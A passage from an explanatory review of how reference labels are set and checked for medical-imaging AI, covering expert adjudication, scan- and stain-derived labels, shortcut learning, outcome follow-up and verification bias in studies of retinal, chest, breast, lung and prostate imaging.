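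Certified photographers then took four stereoscopic pairs of photographs of each eye, covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with a cross-sectional scan. Three readers at the Wisconsin centre graded the photographs without seeing the software's output. They decided by majority vote rather than discussion, so the strength of this standard came from the extra imaging and the readers' independence. IDx, the software's maker, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the data were final.

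IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. The trial's main estimates were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and the FDA authorised the software partly on these results. Forty participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts had judged the same flat photographs as the software. The experts disagreed so much that its AUC of 0.980 in one laboratory study was statistically indistinguishable from a perfect algorithm's, so their judgments could not have shown any further improvement. Sensitivity fell to 87.2% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the reading centre's wider, stereoscopic view and better photographs, and partly to the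 trial's more representative patients, but the trial cannot separate these effects.

The cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the readers had identified only six of them, even with stereoscopic photographs. Discussion might have helped them find a few more, but in the rest the swelling may not have been visible to them. The software flagged 16 of the 19, although it could have been responding to other signs of retinopathy in the same eyes.

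### Chest X-rays and breast biopsies

In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) used adjudication by radiologists to set the answers for their tests. According to HealthDay (2019), the team labeled 657,954 training images using language-processing software and expert review, and tested the models on 1,818 images from a hospital network and 1,962 from ChestX-ray14, a public dataset.

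On the public images, the AUC was 0.94 for a collapsed lung, 0.91 for nodules or masses, 0.94 for airspace opacity and 0.81 for fractures. On the hospital network's images, the AUC for nodules or masses was only 0.72. The two figures for nodules or masses are not directly comparable, because Majkowska and colleagues adjusted the hospital results to reflect the network's ordinary patients. Still, the gap is a reminder that careful labels do not guarantee that a result will hold on images from elsewhere.

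The team also released its adjudicated labels for 4,374 of the public images. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one of the researchers called the dataset's existing labels "noisy" and said results based on them were hard to interpret. The new labels should contain fewer slips, although Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* acknowledges that the significance of some findings depends on clinical information about the patient.

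Pathologists also disagree about biopsies, which doctors often treat as the definitive test of what a scan shows. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared the diagnoses of practising US pathologists with the consensus of three experts. Each of 115 pathologists read 60 single-slide cases. They gave the same diagnosis as the experts in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%.

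In *Diagnostic concordance in breast biopsies* (Jensen, 2015), pathologists agreed with a panel of three experts on 96% of readings of invasive cancer. They agreed least often on atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and gave a less serious diagnosis than the panel in 35% of atypia readings. These may not all be the pathologists' mistakes, because the panel could have had a lower threshold for calling cells atypical.

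The study upset many pathologists. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes their concern that it seemed to show errors in nearly a quarter of diagnoses. That figure overstates the error rate in routine work, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult specimens. EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists* reports that 30% were atypia and another 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Still, a more accurate model would help most with borderline specimens like these, and biopsy labels are least useful there for confirming the improvement.

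### Keeping the panel's doubt in the score

If experts cannot settle a case, forcing them to choose one label hides useful information. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a way to account for this uncertainty when scoring a model. They applied it to photographs of skin conditions, for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses from a list of 419.

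The usual method gives a diagnosis one point for each dermatologist who ranks it first, half a point for each who ranks it second and a third of a point for each who ranks it third. It treats the diagnosis with the most points as correct. In one of the study's examples, six dermatologists looked at the same growth. One named only melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two ranked melanoma below haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Another didn't mention melanoma at all. A small change in the weight given to each opinion can change which diagnosis gets the most points.

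Stutz and colleagues instead drew 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the diagnoses, based on the dermatologists' rankings, and checked how often a model's answer included the leading diagnosis. For this growth, a model whose top three diagnoses omitted melanoma was right in 70% of the draws under one statistical method and 52% under another. A model that listed both melanoma and haemangioma was right in at least 99% under either method. The spread of the draws depends on how much one trusts the dermatologists. The researchers had no good way to measure this, so they reported results for a range of levels of trust.

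For at least a quarter of the cases, there was substantial doubt about which diagnosis should come first. A model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, enough to change which of two similar models looks better. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to match the leading two or three diagnoses, and the ranking of the four models tested also changed.

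Two dermatologists then reviewed some of the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information, such as inconclusive photographs, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The exercise was informal, but if they were right, further discussion would have resolved few of these cases, and asking the patient questions or doing a test would have been more useful.

Ignoring doubt about the right diagnosis can also make a model seem more cautious than it is. Stutz (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied a method that has a model list enough diagnoses to include the right one a chosen share of the time. When the team set that share to 72% using voted labels, the lists' coverage of the dermatologists' actual opinions fell short by an average of 10%. Drawing labels in proportion to the experts' support for each diagnosis closed the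 gap.

The main model in the skin study, like the simpler latent class models, assumes that experts form their opinions independently. If all six dermatologists made the same wrong diagnosis, the model would therefore treat it as almost certainly correct.

A panel's individual opinions are also useful for comparing a model fairly with a panel member. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of three dermatologists at a time, which removes the advantage that each doctor had in the comparison by Gulshan and colleagues. The public dataset did not clearly separate the three doctors' diagnoses, so the researchers could reconstruct the individual opinions for only 78 of the 318 cases that all three had considered gradable. Those 78 cases had more possible diagnoses per case, and the dermatologists had been less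 confident about them, so the results may not apply to ordinary cases.

### When pathologists define the disease

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the cancer-screening researcher Gilbert Welch (2019) raise a more basic objection to expert labels, arguing that early cancer has no gold standard. Doctors and patients want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist can report only whether its cells meet the definition of cancer. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, summarises their concern that faster, cheaper image analysis would encourage more testing and so find more cancers that would never have done harm.

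The pathologists in Elmore's study usually agreed about invasive cancer but often disagreed about atypia, which fits the claim in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* that disagreement is much greater for small, early cancers than for large, obvious ones. A panel could still correct a pathologist who had overlooked a cluster of cells or misapplied the written criteria. But even a unanimous panel would establish only that a lesion meets those criteria, not that it would harm the patient. A model that reproduced the panel's labels perfectly would also diagnose any harmless cancers that the panel had diagnosed.

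Adamson and Welch propose having a diverse panel of pathologists review each biopsy used to train an AI system, and teaching the system three categories: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, and disagreement. Doctors could then consider less aggressive treatment for lesions in the disagreement category. This is a sensible way to keep a model from giving confident labels to cases that divide experts.

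The middle category would need careful definition, however, because larger panels would put more lesions in it. If each pathologist independently had a 95% chance of calling a lesion cancer, a panel of three would unanimously call it cancer 86% of the time, but a panel of ten would do so only 60% of the time. The same lesion could move from "cancer" to "disputed" just because a hospital invited more pathologists. Reporting the share of pathologists who chose each diagnosis would avoid this problem.

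The proposal also depends on keeping the pathologists' first opinions, which adjudication is designed to replace. A study that records both the first opinions and the consensus can use the consensus to correct slips and the initial disagreements to show where the diagnosis was in doubt. Adamson and Welch expect patients with a disputed early cancer to do better than those whose cancer every pathologist recognised. That is plausible, but researchers can test it only by following the patients.

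## Labels from a better measurement, and tests for shortcuts

In the IDx-DR trial, cross-sectional scans revealed swelling that expert readers had missed in photographs. Such scans can be used to train a model as well as to test one. Researchers take both a scan and a photograph of each patient, label the patient from the scan, and give the model only the photograph. If the photograph contains a trace of the disease, the model may learn to recognise it even if no expert has noticed it.

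### Predicting a scan result from a flat photograph

*Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) applied this strategy to macular edema. Earlier studies had found that hard exudates, the graders' usual proxy for edema, were a poor guide to it. In one, only 42% of patients with exudates had edema on a scan. In another, a third of the eyes with edema on a scan had no exudates or similar signs in the photograph.

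The team collected 7,072 photographs from a retina clinic in Bangkok, each with an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan of the same eye. Two doctors used the scans to measure the thickness of the retina's centre, and a specialist checked their measurements for 5% of patients. A thickness of at least 250 micrometres counted as edema. The team trained a network on 6,039 of the photographs, without showing it any scans, and tested it on the other 1,033, which came from different patients.

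| Reader of the photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positive calls that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Three retina specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% | 36–38% |

The model's AUC was 0.89. For the table, the team chose a cut-off that gave the model about the same sensitivity as the specialists. At a cut-off that matched the specialists' specificity instead, the model detected 96% of the edema.

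The model was clearly better than the specialists when judged against the scans, but this does not prove that it can detect more in a photograph than they could. The specialists were grading by exudates, as screening programmes do, and exudates are a weak guide, which explains part of the gap. Specialists who practised on photographs with the scan results beside them might close some of it.

Two further results suggest that the model had learned something about swelling. Of the edema it missed, 35% was borderline, in eyes with retinas less than 275 micrometres thick, compared with 17% for the specialists. The team also retrained the network on circles cut from the photographs. A circle reaching one optic-disc diameter from the centre of the retina gave an AUC above 0.85, close to the result for the whole photograph. Circles centred on the optic disc had to reach 2.5 disc diameters, roughly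 as far as the centre of the retina, before the AUC passed 0.8.

The team then tried the model on 990 photographs from a US population, taken with a different camera and labelled using a different scanner and definition of edema. The model's sensitivity fell from 85% to 57%. Human graders caught only 55% of the edema in these photographs, and the model still had higher specificity (91%, compared with 79%). Since the graders' sensitivity also fell, the new definition and the different patients probably explain much of the model's drop.

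### The same task in four countries

Liu, Ali and colleagues built a successor and tested it much more widely in *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema* (2022). Google funded the study and helped to run it. The team used about 1.17 million images for training and tuning, nearly all from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where another AI system had generated labels from the scans. They fixed the cut-off in advance for the main test, which covered 3,060 eyes from screening programmes in Australia, India and Thailand. The experts again graded the photographs by looking for exudates.

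| Test population | Sensitivity: model / experts | Specificity: model / experts | AUC: 2020 model / 2022 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 71% / 66% | 86% / 57% | 0.73 / 0.86 |
| India | 84% / 72% | 77% / 44% | 0.74 / 0.89 |
| Thailand | 100% / 77% | 66% / 78% | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| All three | 81% / 70% | 80% / 59% | 0.80 / 0.88 |

Overall, the new model produced about half as many false alarms as the experts. In Thailand its specificity was lower than theirs, although the difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off separately for each site.

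The last column shows that the 2020 model ranked eyes well at the Thai hospital that had supplied its training images, but much less well in Australia and India. Difficult photographs cannot fully explain the drop, because the 2022 model did far better on the same eyes. Even with scan-derived labels, the 2020 model had learned something that worked best at the Thai hospital.

In Britain, the team tested the new model on 698 eyes that screeners had already flagged for possible edema. Scans showed thickening in only 37. Used as a second reader, the model would have kept all 37 and cut false alarms from 661 to 129. With so few diseased eyes, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 90%. The patients also came from Moorfields, so this was not a test at a new hospital.

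Even with a scan, the diagnosis depends on how edema is defined. If it is defined by fluid inside the retina instead of thickening, 162 of the British eyes had the disease. The model missed nine of them, none of which had thickening. Across the study, only 20% to 66% of the eyes that met either definition met both. OCT can show whether a retina is thick or contains fluid, but specialists still have to decide which finding should lead to a referral.

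Researchers only partly know what the models respond to. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network altered photographs until a model classified them as showing edema, adding exudates and brightening the centre of the retina. This fits some of the new model's mistakes, which occurred in photographs with poor contrast or shadows over the centre. Brightness may be a faint but real sign of swelling, though poor lighting could imitate or hide that sign.

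### An extra stain for lymph nodes

In pathology, a second stain can provide the better measurement. When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the sentinel lymph nodes first, so surgeons remove these nodes and pathologists search them for tumour cells. The ordinary stain colours all the tissue, so a tiny cluster is easy to miss. An antibody stain that attaches to keratin proteins makes the tumour cells stand out.

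CAMELYON16, a public contest, used the antibody stain to set its answers but gave the contestants' algorithms only slides with the ordinary stain. According to *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017), the organisers collected 399 slides from two Dutch hospitals. Students outlined the metastases and a pathologist checked every slide. The organisers used the antibody stain for all difficult cases and for every slide that looked negative, but not for obvious metastases. They therefore had a good chance of finding tumours that everyone would have missed on the ordinary stain, which avoids the main fault of discrepant analysis.

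Eleven pathologists read the 129 test slides in a session meant to resemble routine work, with a suggested limit of two hours. A twelfth read them with no time limit and took about 30 hours.

| Reader | AUC for whole slides |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.994 |
| Five best algorithms, mean | 0.960 |
| Pathologist without a time limit | 0.966 |
| Eleven pathologists, mean (range) | 0.810 (0.738–0.884) |

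Most of the slides that the eleven pathologists missed had only small metastases. They caught 92.9% of slides with a metastasis wider than 2 millimetres, but only 38.3% of slides whose largest metastasis was between 0.2 and 2 millimetres. The pathologist who worked without a time limit raised no false alarms but still missed 27.6% of the individual metastases.

The best algorithm could match the unhurried pathologist's detection rate with a single false alarm in the 80 normal slides. Its lead over the hurried panel is convincing, but its lead over her may be partly luck, because it was the best of 32 entries on one small test set. The contest also didn't test detection of the smallest deposits, because the organisers left out slides that contained only isolated tumour cells, whose clinical importance is disputed.

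All the test slides came from the two hospitals that had supplied the training slides. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports that a later algorithm, LYNA, reached an AUC of 99% on the contest's slides and was also tested on 108 slides from another laboratory, which used a different scanner. Those slides came from only 20 patients. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a review, still lists reproducibility across centres and dependence on curated datasets among the obstacles to using such models in hospitals.

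### Patients' own reports of pain

Some conditions have no better scan or stain, but patients can report the symptoms that matter. Radiologists rate knee arthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a five-level scale from the 1950s. Patients with the same grade report very different amounts of pain, and in the United States Black patients report more than others. Their extra pain may come from stress and other causes outside the knee, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses.

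Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team that included the computer scientist Jure Leskovec trained a network to predict each patient's score on a pain questionnaire from an X-ray of both knees. The team used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for development and 11,320 from another 1,295 people for testing.

The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Both figures are low, so neither measure would predict a particular patient's pain well. The network explained more of the difference between groups than the grade did. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap to 9.7 points, or by about 9%, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1 points, or by 43%.

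Training on the radiologists' grades could hardly have produced this result, because the team suspected those grades were incomplete. But pain is a less specific label than retinal thickness or a stained tumour cell. It depends on mood, work and many other things, and a network may detect signs of those in an X-ray as well as signs of the joint's condition.

### Signals that no expert can see

Any fact in a patient's record can serve as a label, including facts that doctors would not expect to find in an image. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 people, using age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other measurements as labels.

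The networks identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. Their age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age for everyone. They did much worse on smoking, with an AUC of 0.71, and on body mass index, where the average error of 3.29 was only slightly better than the 3.62 from guessing the mean.

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether patients would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years, with labels taken from follow-up. It reached an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator, but the comparison is based on only 150 events. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, so the network could have achieved most of its performance by estimating each patient's age. Age is a risk factor, but a doctor already knows it, and a photograph is useful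 for predicting heart disease only if it adds information that isn't on the patient's chart.

To see what the networks were using, the team mapped the regions that most influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know which prediction a map belonged to found that the maps for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure highlighted blood vessels, and those for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. These are sensible places to look, but the team made the maps with smaller networks trained for this purpose, not with the networks that produced the published results. The maps also show only where a signal lies, not what it is.

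*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Each network was trained on chest X-rays from one of three US collections, and identified patients who described themselves as Black with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. When tested on the other two collections, the networks still had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Networks could also identify race, somewhat less accurately, from chest CT scans and X-rays of the neck and hand.

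If a diagnostic model used this information to underdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist checking its answers against the same images would have no way to notice, because humans can't see the information in them.

### How correct labels can teach a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a given dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Better measurement makes the labels more accurate, but a model trained on them can still learn shortcuts.

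Suppose researchers pool 1,000 photographs from a retina clinic, where 27% of eyes have edema, with 1,000 from a screening programme, where 4% do. The two sites use different cameras, and every label comes from a perfect scan. A model that recognised only the camera, and scored every clinic photograph above every screening photograph, would place 270 of the 310 diseased eyes in the top half but only 730 of the 1,690 healthy ones. Its AUC would be 0.72, although it had learned nothing about edema. Testing on photographs held back from this pool would not expose the problem, because they would have the same link between camera and disease.

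Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

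For both hospitals, a network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images. It may have used clues such as the marker that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. Networks could also recognise which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray, and emergency and ward patients may have different rates of pneumonia.

The pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. The drop is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because people labelled the Indiana images after reading the radiologists' reports, while two different language programs labelled the others.

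### Changing one thing at a time

Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids most of these doubts. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The images came from the same sources throughout, so the extra accuracy must have come largely from recognising which hospital an image came from.

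Testing at another hospital is the most common check, but a single such test can mislead. Zech and colleagues trained one network only on images from Mount Sinai and another only on images from the NIH. Both did as well on images from Indiana as on images from their own hospital, but each did worse on images from the other's hospital. A team that had tested only on the Indiana images would have concluded that both networks generalised. Testing at another hospital also cannot expose a shortcut that works everywhere. If every hospital X-rays its very ill patients in bed, a model that recognises bedside X-rays will score well at all of them.

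When a suspected cause of a network's performance appears in the records, researchers can measure how well it predicts the same label on its own. Banerjee and colleagues did this for networks that predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and patients' disease labels gave at most 0.61, far below the networks' results. The networks also performed about as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings. This is strong evidence against each of the obvious explanations on its own. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of several could still be responsible, and a number like body mass index captures much less about a patient's build than an X-ray does.

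The researchers also damaged the X-rays to find out which information let the network recognise race. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. Shrinking the images to 160 pixels across left it above 0.95. Blacking out any one-ninth of the image made almost no difference, which rules out a marker in one corner. After one kind of filtering, the radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays, but a network trained on them still recognised race. Only severe damage removed the signal, and it would probably have ruined the images for diagnosis as well.

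So the signal is spread throughout the image and does not depend on one hospital's equipment. The networks passed all these tests, which makes it unlikely that they were exploiting a simple artefact. But no one has explained what the signal consists of, and the tests didn't give doctors a way to check it.

In another experiment, more relevant to diagnosis, the researchers took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, and kept the other layers frozen. The resulting model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that disease models probably learn cues to race and use them. The result is evidence that the models learn these cues, but it doesn't show that they use them, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its answers. Comparing the disease model's errors across racial groups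 would be a better test of whether patients are being harmed.

Researchers can also train a model to ignore a suspected shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the view, meaning the direction in which the X-ray beam crosses the chest. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from front to back, so the view correlates with illness, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. In this form of adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the view from the first network's output, and the first learns to make that impossible. This model did better than a standard one on images from other hospitals, which suggests that the standard model had been relying on the view.

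This works only for a shortcut that somebody has thought of and recorded. It can also remove useful information. Liu and colleagues trained their edema model to predict age and sex as side tasks because this improved its performance. Their thickness limits for edema differed between men and women, so the correct label depended partly on the patient's sex. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the disease and on how doctors will use the result, so it can't be determined from the images alone.

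### Was the knee model reading race?

*Reading Race* appeared a few months after the knee study and raises the possibility that the knee network used race as a shortcut. Black patients reported more pain, so a network that recognised race could have predicted part of the gap without detecting any damage to the knee.

Leskovec and the rest of the team had checked whether their network was relying on race alone. It predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did even within racial groups, and its predictions remained informative after they adjusted for race, income and education, so it had learned more than race. They also found no sign that it depended on image artefacts or on one recruitment site. But it could have used race as well, which would inflate the 43%.

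A version that the team trained without any Black patients is more informative, because it had no opportunity to associate Black patients with greater pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Versions trained on equally large but more diverse groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team attributes this increase to the network learning from diverse data about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients. The same increase would also occur if the network had learned to recognize race to some extent.

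Leskovec told Stanford HAI that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee". The evidence supports this well for about a fifth of the racial gap. The rest of the 43% could reflect overlooked damage, race or both, and the team could not identify which features of the knee the network used.

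## What later happened to the patient

The knee study relied on patients' reports of pain. Researchers can also check a model against what happened to patients after the image was taken. Hospitals and screening programmes keep old images along with records of later biopsies, diagnoses and deaths, so a team can run a new model on a ten-year-old scan and check immediately whether the patient developed cancer. If every expert missed a tumour on the scan but doctors found it later, a model that flags the scan counts as correct.

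### How researchers label an old image

Researchers choose a follow-up window, then usually count an image as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within it, and as negative if the patient reached the end without a diagnosis, ideally with a later clear scan. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish team matched mammograms to national registries and followed each woman until her next screening or for up to 24 months.

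If follow-up ends right after screening, a study records only the cancers that screening found, so it cannot show that a model detected a cancer the screening radiologists missed. Longer follow-up adds interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* reviewed six mammography studies that reported error rates. Cancer prevalence was 0.64% to 0.71% in the two studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% in the four that also counted interval cancers.

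If the follow-up window is long, some tumours may count as misses even though no reader could have found them. A tumour diagnosed two years after a scan may not have existed at the time of the scan.

### Mammograms in Britain and the United States

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, used this method in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. They compared their model with the decisions that radiologists had made when the women were screened. Each follow-up window was the usual interval between screenings plus three months.

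| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the test set | 25,856 | 3,097 |
| Follow-up window | 39 months | 27 months |
| Women with cancer in the window | 414 | 686 |
| Model's lead in sensitivity | 2.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Model's lead in specificity | 1.2 points | 5.7 points |

The US set has so many cancers because the team deliberately added them. In Britain, the model beat the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. For the second radiologist and the pair's final decision, the team showed only that the model was not worse by more than five points.

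A version of the model trained only on British images beat the US radiologists by 8.1 percentage points in sensitivity and 3.5 in specificity. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of the American hospital. In a separate test, six US radiologists made new readings of 500 of the American cases. Their average AUC was 0.625, and the model's was 0.740.

Other researchers could not easily check these results. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) called the team's paper "a promotion of a closed technology". They objected that the team had not released its code and had left out settings needed to rebuild the model, such as the learning rate for two of its three networks.

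In a published reply, McKinney and several co-authors supplied the missing settings. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, and that another group had already published results on them. They had no right to share the American images. They argued that most of the code built on open-source software and that much of the rest only managed data on Google's own computers. They declined to release the trained model because regulators would probably class it as a medical device and it might leak information about the patients in its training data.

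These are reasonable grounds for withholding a model, but Haibe-Kains and colleagues had also suggested an easier remedy. A team that cannot share its images can publish the model's prediction and the correct label for each case, so that others can redo the statistics. The reply did not take up this suggestion. Publishing those data would have let outsiders check the most important claim, that the model beat the radiologists, even though they still could not have rebuilt the model.

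### Lung scans and the length of the window

*End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues, 2019) used scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US trial of CT screening. There were 42,290 scans from 14,851 people, 578 of whom developed biopsy-confirmed cancer within a year (Ridley, *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans*). An earlier version of the work, *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning* (2018), counted a scan as positive if a biopsy confirmed lung cancer in the same screening year.

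The model had an AUC of 0.944 on 6,716 test cases and did about as well on 1,139 cases from elsewhere. In a comparison with six radiologists, it beat all six when neither had an earlier scan of the patient, with a false-positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a false-negative rate 5 points lower. When both had an earlier scan, it only matched them. Radiologists doing annual screening have an earlier scan for everyone except newcomers, so the second result is closer to ordinary practice.

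Ridley also gives results for two follow-up windows, with the trial's original readings rescored under newer guidelines. With a one-year window, the model's sensitivity was 83.7% and the readers' was 77.9%. With a two-year window, these fell to 64.7% and 54.2%, while specificity hardly changed. Sensitivity fell because the longer window added cancers that were harder to see on the scan or were not there yet.

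Sybil, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, uses one CT scan to estimate the chance of a lung cancer diagnosis within one, two, three, four, five and six years. *Sybil* (Mikhael, 2023) describes tests on 6,282 further NLST scans, 8,821 from Massachusetts General and 12,280 from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. The AUCs below come from Massachusetts General Hospital's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk From a Single CT*.

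| Test set | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLST | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Massachusetts General | 0.86 | 0.82 | Too little follow-up |
| Chang Gung | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Many of the cancers diagnosed in the first year were probably already visible as nodules. The six-year figure is harder to interpret because Sybil may be detecting very early traces of a tumour, or it may be recognising lungs that are generally at risk, for example from smoking. Massachusetts General Hospital reports that Sybil performs similarly whatever the person's smoking history, which suggests that smoking isn't the whole explanation.

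The results also depend on who the people without cancer are. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* tested Sybil on hospital patients who all had a nodule that had not gone away. Its one-year AUC was only 0.666. Sybil was not built for scans with contrast dye, but the AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.678, in the 121 patients scanned without it. In a screening programme, a model can rank most people correctly by detecting whether they have a suspicious nodule, but here Sybil had to tell dangerous nodules from harmless ones.

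In a Korean study of 18,057 people, Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.91, but *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (Hall, 2025) describes the results as mixed overall. *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* (Yee) reports that the researchers saw potential for Sybil to predict future cancers in people who had smoked heavily.

### Verification bias

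A biopsy is a much better test than a second look at the scan, but doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious. Suppose that 100 people have cancer and radiologists send 70 of them for biopsy. A model flags 65 of those 70, plus 20 of the 30 the radiologists cleared. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the radiologists appear to have found all 70 cancers and the model only 65. Among all 100 patients, the radiologists found 70 cancers and the model found 85.

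Specificity is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose there are also 900 healthy people. The radiologists send 90 of them for biopsy. The model flags 60 of those 90 and 90 of the other 810.

| | Sensitivity, biopsied only | Sensitivity, everyone | Specificity, biopsied only | Specificity, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 100% | 70% | 0% | 90% |
| Model | 92.9% | 85% | 33.3% | 83.3% |

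Verification bias has reversed both comparisons. The model is better at finding cancer and worse at ruling it out in healthy people, but the results from biopsied patients suggest the opposite.

All 959 men analysed in *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) had a biopsy, and 86.5% had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer serious enough that doctors would want to find it. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, compared with 91.3% and 37.2% for the AI software. Because doctors had already chosen these men for biopsy, the figures are a poor guide to whether the radiologists or the software would do better on everyone who has a scan.

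Researchers can include the other patients by assuming that they were healthy. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) did this for men with a negative MRI and no biopsy. The assumption was plausible for most of them, since 90.4% had a low level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) for the size of their prostate. But the radiologists' readings of these men then automatically counted as correct, and any man the software flagged counted as a false alarm. This may account for some of the gap between the radiologists' AUC of 0.95 and the software's 0.91.

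Follow-up is a better solution, even when incomplete. In the worked example, 30 people with cancer had no biopsy. If 15 of their cancers are found within three years, including 10 that the model had flagged, the radiologists' measured sensitivity falls to 82.4% and the model's becomes 88.2%. These figures correctly rank the model ahead of the radiologists, though they still understate the gap.

### Prostate scans with biopsies and follow-up

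PI-CAI, a large study of prostate MRI, used both biopsies and follow-up records to determine which men had significant cancer. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Diagnosing Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Men with suspicious scans had biopsies, while men with clear scans had either a routine 12-sample biopsy or none. To confirm that a man did not have significant cancer, the researchers searched hospital records and national registries covering at least three years after the scan.

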